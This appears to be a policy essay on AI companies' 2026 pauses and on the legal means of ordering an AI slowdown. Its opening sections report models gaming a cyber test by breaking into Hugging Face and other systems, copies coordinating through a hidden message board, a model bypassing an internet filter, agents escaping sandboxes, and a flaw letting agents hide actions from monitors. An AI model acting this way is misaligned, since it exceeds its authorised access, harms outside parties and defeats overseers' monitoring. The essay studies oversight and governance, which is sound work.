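OpenAI's first pause followed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main cause as cheating. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, and many got stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They looked for the answers online and broke into other companies' systems to find them. Copies working on separate tasks also shared discoveries through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's software. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it was not running such monitoring on those tests.

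OpenAI had already restarted the tests once that month, after fixing a crash whose cause it didn't yet understand. In early July, the models' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and inadvertently erased the message board. The tests resumed, and the models soon set up a new board. Another team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders handling the crash didn't know about the board or understand what it meant.

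The later response was much broader. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then checked each type of job before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release and held off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Neither post mentions a pause in pretraining.

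Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, its next model. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore kept many Astra jobs on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with the safety research jobs.

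OpenAI's new rules require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it checks. It also wanted stronger evidence that its models were behaving as intended, but didn't say how strong.

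The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new safeguards didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the model bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models.

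This time, OpenAI tested its defences before restarting by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of agents that moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says it found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet while hiding from the monitors. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

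Outsiders could check little of this at the time. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reported flaws they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

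Eleven days was enough time to find and fix software flaws, but hardly enough to change how a model behaves when it can't solve a task honestly, behavior that had caused much of the trouble in July.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. Like any limit on releases, the decision wouldn't necessarily slow OpenAI's research.

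### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic had similar problems. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

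Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused some reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks because it considered them higher-risk. According to OODA Loop's article of the same title, most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement on 31 August. Some environments had to wait for staff to review them or for better monitoring tools.

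It's less clear when the outside tests restarted. Reuters reported on 31 August that they had already resumed with new safeguards, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that the same announcement gave no date for lifting the pause.

Stopping the tests reduced the risk of another break-in, but outside tests are one of the main ways to learn what a new model can do. A company that keeps training while it stops testing could end up with a more dangerous model and less evidence about it. The tests weren't fully reliable, however. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release hadn't warned it that its models might misbehave this badly.

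Starting in early April, Anthropic also moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. The moves began around the time it decided not to release its Mythos model publicly, almost four months before it disclosed the three incidents.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic's November decision delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, mainly so that the company could align the model better and protect its weights from theft. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training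 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by pausing that long. The effect on overall progress is much smaller. A company that stopped all capability research for six weeks would lose about 12% of a year's work, and Anthropic has postponed only pretraining, so its experiments could continue.

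Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay would require Anthropic to give anything up. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. This is plausible because Anthropic finished training an unreleased model in September or October. Another reader replied that a fake delay would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

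A third reader, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle. He added that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total, so Anthropic may have lost little time relative to OpenAI.

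Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading doesn't show what investors thought of the decision, and they might react differently to a delay that made the company lose its lead.

### Written promises to pause

A company could make its pauses more predictable by promising in advance what would trigger them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

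That exception removes most of the pledge's value in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If Amodei is right that companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the new policy might not have required the November delay. Anthropic delayed anyway, so a company can pause without a written promise, but outsiders can't count on Anthropic to do so again.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a more visible effect, because the critical rating led to tighter controls on Astra while it was still in training. However, the July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company hadn't applied the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

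A promise to pause after an incident also depends on the company finding the incident and admitting it. KTVU's list for 2026 includes break-ins by Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini models. Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### Why one company may not slow down alone

Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by racing, whatever its rivals do, even if all would prefer that nobody raced. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argues that companies have to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive.

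The dilemma can arise even if a company cares only about safety. RogerDearnaley imagines a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. That company would expect a worse outcome if it stopped and the competitor didn't.

The result changes if the competitor might slow down too. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95% when both slow down, and let p be the probability that the competitor follows the company's example. Stopping is then the better choice when:

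0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

This requires p to be above about 57%. The 95% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how an agreement can help by making a company confident enough in its rivals to slow down too.

Companies judge their own safety, which weakens the argument that the safer developer should keep going to stay ahead of its rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic each think they are the safer developer, both will carry on, and at least one will be wrong. The argument also leaves out temporary pauses. A company with a three-month lead could pause for six weeks to do safety work and still be ahead.

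### Amodei's three-step plan

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on slowing down. In the second, Amodei summarises the plan:

1. AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to control the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks international coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

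Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the first essay the same day. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter of a slowdown, but notes that the supporters disagree on how to achieve it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post. His only specific commitment in it is to admit evaluators as Anthropic had. He didn't name a model that OpenAI would delay or a limit it would accept.

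Evaluators may discover that a company is moving too fast, but the plan relies on governments to slow it down. The US government wasn't willing to do that. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump dismissing the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX".

Trump was more open to companies checking themselves. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei thinks the accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures could help show whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a company could adopt all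 of them without slowing down.

The companies also kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google followed on 30 September with Gemini 4 Argon, initially for a restricted group of users (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). The endorsements made little visible difference in the first few weeks, though both companies had probably done most of the work on these models before the essay came out, and neither had promised to hold them back.

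Hassabis had earlier proposed a more formal arrangement, in which a standards body would test frontier models from across the industry, and other AI leaders have endorsed the plan (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). If the companies agreed in advance to stop when a model failed the tests, each would have less reason to fear stopping alone. As of August, Siegler found no formal agreement to slow down and called the pauses ad hoc.

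### The antitrust lawsuit

A formal agreement between companies to slow down could violate US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, much as it forbids them to fix prices. A company can delay a product on its own, but the same delay may be illegal if it is part of a deal with rivals.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders endorsed it. The plaintiffs also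 claim that talks began months earlier, citing the July letter.

ETV Bharat reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself for safety, and its right to ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a joint slowdown, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition is dangerous. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they agreed to slow down and defended the agreement on safety grounds.

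The plaintiffs may find it harder to prove that the companies agreed to anything. Altman's endorsement didn't commit OpenAI to any delay, and the signatories of the July letter asked for government help, which the plaintiffs say is acceptable. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something, even though Anthropic and Google announced new frontier models within two weeks of the lawsuit.

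In his September essay, Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. That is true of measures each company can take alone, such as inviting evaluators or tightening security. But a deal to postpone training until an agreed date would be much closer to what antitrust law forbids, and a waiver that covered only conversations might not protect it.

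The four companies hadn't responded to the allegations by 19 September, and no ruling appears to have followed. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage a joint slowdown, because the companies' lawyers would have to consider how every discussion of a slowdown might look in court.

### The complaint from smaller companies

Smaller AI companies fear that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a research group backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR in WKAR's report that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if everyone stopped, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, thinks a private agreement would entrench the few companies with the most compute, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade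 Commission, warns that rivals that can't compete on quality may have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

How right they are depends on who has to stop. If the whole industry froze at once, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If only companies above a certain capability level had to wait, his institute could keep working and catch up. But once it reached the same limit, it could no longer win customers by building a more capable model, and the leaders would still have more chips and better-known products.

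Safety requirements could also favour large companies. The cost of monitoring like OpenAI's grows with the amount of work it covers, so a small developer would pay less. But securing a research system takes skilled engineers even if the company trains only a few models, and most start-ups could not spare 150 of them.

The leaders therefore have a commercial reason to support a joint slowdown, whether or not they fear the technology. Siegler mentions other motives that cynics might suspect, such as cutting costs before a stock market listing or coping with a shortage of compute. These motives don't explain OpenAI's pauses very well, since the pauses followed real security failures and, by the company's account, delayed its research at great cost. Anthropic's November delay is harder to judge because no such failure preceded it.

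An agreement would give the companies more room to serve their own interests than separate pauses would. They could agree to stop the activities that matter most to their challengers and continue those that protect their lead. A government that granted the waiver Amodei wants could reduce this risk by consulting smaller developers first and requiring the companies to publish the terms of any deal.

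## Finding the legal authority to order a slowdown

Companies can choose to pause their own work, but a government needs legal authority to make them pause, and few governments have it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 AI laws, policies and similar documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop or when a system may restart.

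The US Congress hasn't passed a law that lets anyone order a halt to AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, complains that no federal agency has "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". Officials who wanted to slow AI would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, or ask for a new one. The table compares the main routes and gives rough estimates of their timings.

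| Route | Who could give the order | Reach inside the company | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14,409 | Nobody | Voluntary testing before release | Up to 30 days of testing | Companies can refuse |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Foreign staff | Hours | American staff can carry on |
| Emergency economic powers | President | Doubtful for purely domestic work | Days | Needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest |
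| Defense Production Act | President | Possibly, by taking over compute | Days to months | Congress meant it to increase production |
| Injunction | Judge | Yes, for the company in the case | Days to years | Needs a plaintiff and proof of likely harm |
| State frontier laws | Nobody | Reports only | No power to stop | Federal law could override them |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Mainly the European market | Probably months | Leaves most research alone |
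| New federal law | Whoever Congress names | Whatever Congress chooses | Days to years | Congress has to pass it |

### The 2026 executive order and what followed

President Trump almost didn't issue his order on frontier AI. In May, the White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony, then canceled it about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) attribute the cancellation to a few last-minute calls, and note that the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

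Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and they face no penalty if they decline. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

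Section 3(c) of the order also rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models. The president keeps his powers under other laws and could replace the order at any time, but the order itself can't stop a training run. It might not cover the models most relevant to a slowdown, because a model could be excellent at AI research without crossing a threshold for hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that 30 days may be too short to find a model's risks.

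Ten days later, the government acted much more forcefully. According to Perez, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

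The department hasn't published the directive or stated its legal basis. Officials pointed to a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier to block the method and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

Anthropic might have struggled to overturn the directive in court. If the directive was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute, Anthropic couldn't have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from that law.

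Export controls can also affect research, because US law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. A directive covering unreleased models or research code could therefore slow a company with many foreign researchers, though its American researchers could keep working with all of its chips.

That same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024. OpenAI released the model more widely about two weeks after the first reports of the delay.

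*What Should Be Done* (2026), a response to these events from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that Trump's supposedly voluntary programme is really a compulsory approval system. Fenwick makes the point more mildly, noting that companies may hesitate to refuse a government that is also a major customer. Both episodes show that officials can quickly delay a release with little or no public legal justification. But neither involved stopping a training run, and a company has much more to lose from an order to stop its research than from a two-week delay. It would therefore be more likely to sue, and the government would then have to name a law that authorised the order.

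### Emergency economic powers

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make companies slow down with little setup. One reader of its proposal replied, "There is no law that lets anyone do this." The reader expected officials to try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act, and expected both attempts to fail.

IEEPA lets the president act in three steps:

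1. Identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from outside the United States.
2. Declare a national emergency.
3. Block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* is the best guide to how judges might treat such an order. Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on most imports. In February 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the act doesn't include imposing tariffs.

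The six justices in the majority agreed that tariffs are a form of tax and that IEEPA never mentions taxes. But they disagreed about the "major questions doctrine", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. This doctrine requires a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough.

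The AI Futures reader overstates the ruling by treating several of Roberts's arguments as the view of the whole Court, including that the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Only three justices joined that part of the opinion. They also rejected an exception for emergencies, and SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Roberts wanted courts to be sceptical when presidents use alleged emergencies to take over powers reserved for Congress. The same three justices considered it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half-century, and they could make the same objection to using it for an AI pause.

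The reasoning that all six justices accepted is less of a problem for a pause, because a pause isn't a tax. The majority called tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from the powers in IEEPA. But the statute explicitly lets the president "prohibit" the "use" of certain property, and an order to stop using a computing cluster looks much more like an exercise of that power.

The foreign connection is harder to establish. The majority described IEEPA's powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An American company training a model for its own use in Texas doesn't obviously fit either description. The government might argue that foreign shareholders or customers have an interest in the company's property. It would also have to show that the threat comes mostly from abroad. That is plausible if the worry is that Chinese spies will steal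 a model, but much less so if the worry is that Americans will lose control of it.

IEEPA seems better suited to restricting foreign access to AI than to pausing domestic research. The outcome of a legal challenge would also depend on how much the government tried to stop. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Supreme Court hasn't settled what makes a question "major" or how strictly the major questions doctrine applies. A two-week stop at one company might not qualify as a major question, but an indefinite halt across the industry almost certainly would.

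### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the president more direct control over American industry. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use it to concentrate frontier AI development in one government project. The act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence, and lets the president control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities involved. If the government took enough of the available compute for its own project, other developers would have too little left to train frontier models.

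A government that wanted a slowdown could use the same powers, for example, to require AI companies to spend a large share of their compute finding flaws in the software that runs power grids and hospitals. This would slow their research without directly banning it. Because the act works through contracts, the government would presumably have to pay for the compute.

The AI Futures reader argues that Congress designed the act to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres produce less would be the kind of reversal the Supreme Court has just rejected. This is a strong objection to an order that leaves chips idle. It is weaker if the government really needs the compute for defence, because the order would then increase the supply available for that purpose. But a judge could still reject the order if officials' statements showed that the defence work was a pretext for slowing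 AI.

The act also lets the government demand information, a power that is easier to defend because a president has already used it for AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, President Biden's 2023 order used it to require reports from companies developing certain powerful models. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but the precedent remains. Officials could use similar reports to learn when a company had crossed a threshold for a slowdown, even if they had no legal power to impose one.

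Four of the act's original seven parts have lapsed, so an official planning to use it would first need to check that the relevant part is still in force.

### Orders that courts later overturn

An order can have a large effect before a court strikes it down. Lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs in 2025 but put their decisions on hold. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this kept the tariffs in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, roughly a year after Trump imposed the first of them. An unlawful AI pause that lasted a year would still give people that time to work on safety.

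A government can't count on getting that long. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a federal judge blocked the ban, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the judge's injunction applied only to the first ban.

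AI companies could use the judge's original argument. If the government stopped the whole industry because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, Google could argue that nobody had shown its own tests to be unsafe. Officials would have a better case if they had measured the same danger at each company or could show that the companies relied on the same flawed safeguards.

The drilling ban also caused damage that outlasted it. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Losses like these give companies a reason to challenge even a short pause in court.

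### Injunctions against AI developers

Someone worried about an AI model could ask a court to order its developer to stop. Unlike the executive branch, the court wouldn't need a law on AI development, because it can issue an injunction based on private claims or existing consumer or competition law. But the Supreme Court has held that a plaintiff who wants to stop the work before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. This is hard to show when experts disagree about whether a model could cause a catastrophe at all.

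Injunctions work better against a company that has already broken the law. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A later court order banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. These orders went further than most of the AI rules discussed so far because they required companies to destroy or stop using existing models. But each order depended on a specific violation, so a regulator couldn't use orders like these to slow frontier AI development as a whole. Perez points out that outsiders can't easily confirm a deletion, so the commission relied on sworn statements from the companies.

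A court can act only if someone brings a case. Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI after the July attack, but another reader of the AI Futures proposal thinks a lawsuit is unlikely because Hugging Face has since agreed to join Nvidia.

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models independently classified about 1,400 reported incidents, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. When a stop was possible but didn't happen, legal authority was mostly what was missing in cases such as fraud and deepfakes. With physical and highly autonomous systems, it was mostly the technical ability to stop them, and without that an order to halt won't achieve much. The percentages are approximate because AI did the classifying, and the incidents involve AI in use rather than in training.

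### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Perez finds that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but don't give officials the power to interrupt a system.

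These laws do cover some of what companies do internally. A commenter on the AI Futures proposal notes that California requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials could learn about a dangerous model this way months before its release, but they would need another law to act on that information.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models, but the governor vetoed it.

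States find it easier to stop an activity that already needs their permission. California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Texas used its control over grid connections and environmental permits to delay data centres. Frontier developers don't need a state permit to train a model, so a state has nothing comparable to suspend. A legislature could change that by requiring a permit for large training runs, though a company might then move the work to another state.

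### The European Commission

The European Union has stronger powers over release than any US state. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the European market. A company that refuses could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

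Perez criticises the act for not making clear who may order a suspension or on what evidence. This criticism applies mainly to the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as the requirement that they have a stop button. The Commission clearly has the authority to suspend general-purpose models, although it still has to decide how much evidence it needs.

The main limitation of the EU AI Act is that it doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If Anthropic trained a model in the United States and used it only to build the next one, the Commission would have little power to intervene. It could discourage such a project by threatening to block later products, because European sales help pay for research. But a company close to automating its research might be willing to delay those sales.

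The Commission may also learn about problems late. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report an incident at RubyGems, a software repository, in May 2026. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suspects that uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers is part of the reason.

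### What OpenAI and Amodei want Congress to pass

A new federal law could avoid most of these problems by specifying who can stop what. OpenAI published a blueprint for one on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single laboratory.

OpenAI's proposed law would require developers of the most capable models to have them evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, but it wouldn't let any official control the pace of development. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, so the main pressure on it would be bad publicity.

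The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the rule's strength depends on CAISI's staffing, because an agency with too few evaluators would keep missing deadlines and companies would keep releasing models. The institute also questions OpenAI's plan to build a network of private assessors from scratch. It thinks using government staff could be faster, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

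For training and internal use, the blueprint relies on regular outside assessments of progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models used internally and the quality of a company's monitoring. This information would make it much easier to decide when to slow down, but OpenAI would leave that decision to a later law.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. One national standard would be simpler for companies. However, if Congress overrode these state laws before it gave a federal agency the power to stop a model, states could no longer fill the gap.

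Anthropic has moved towards supporting stronger rules. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for transparency laws, chip export controls and better data because nothing more seemed possible. He now thought these measures weren't enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to go beyond Trump's order by requiring tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Decoder adds that, under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, as aviation authorities can keep unsafe aircraft out of service.

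The June plan focused on deployment, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against giving regulators overly broad powers. In November, Amodei went further and outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits such as the waiting period, and pacing of the frontier. This version would let the agency block a model's training as well as its deployment.

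The difference between the two plans would have mattered during OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so CAISI's evaluation before release wouldn't have applied to it. OpenAI's outside assessors might have noticed the weak monitoring beforehand, but nobody could have ordered the company to stop the tests. Amodei's agency might have been able to stop the model's training, but the power to block training doesn't automatically include the power to stop a test. A law would have to cover testing and internal use explicitly.

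OpenAI may no longer regard its June plan as sufficient, since Altman and Brockman went on to propose their capability ceiling in November.

Members of Congress have proposed several related bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act from July 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. Congress hadn't passed a law for stopping AI by early October, when Perez completed his study. Amodei calls his November proposal an early outline, so legislators would still have to turn it into a bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that is unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

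### How quickly Congress could act

The reader who doubted the AI Futures proposal estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Congress would have to pass the law and fund an agency, which would then have to hire staff, publish a draft rule, collect comments and issue a final version. The reader estimated that the rule-writing alone would take 12 to 24 months. If the process began now, it would finish between 2030 and 2032, while the latest of the AI Futures team's median forecasts for automated coding is 2030.

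Another reader replied that Congress can pass a law within days during an emergency. Past crises provide examples of both fast and slow legislation.

| Law | Starting point | Time until the president signed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 7 days |
| CARES Act | Covid-19 emergency declaration, 2020 | 14 days |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 2008 | 18 days |
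| USA PATRIOT Act | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 45 days |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Enron bankruptcy, 2001 | 8 months |
| Dodd–Frank Act | Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 2008 | 22 months |

The fastest laws mostly gave money or powers to officials already in place. Dodd–Frank took longer and told regulators to write hundreds more rules. By this comparison, Congress could pass an inference-only pause quickly because it needs only a short list of banned activities. The 70% and 25% compute floors would take longer because someone would have to define safety research and train the auditors.

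Congress could also shorten the time between passing a law and using it. Agencies don't always have to write a general rule before they can stop something dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. It could do this because a statute already allowed it to issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, and airlines could challenge the order only afterwards.

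Other safety laws give regulators less freedom. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order for up to 60 days if going to court first isn't practical. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site, so the Labor Department has to ask a judge to do it.

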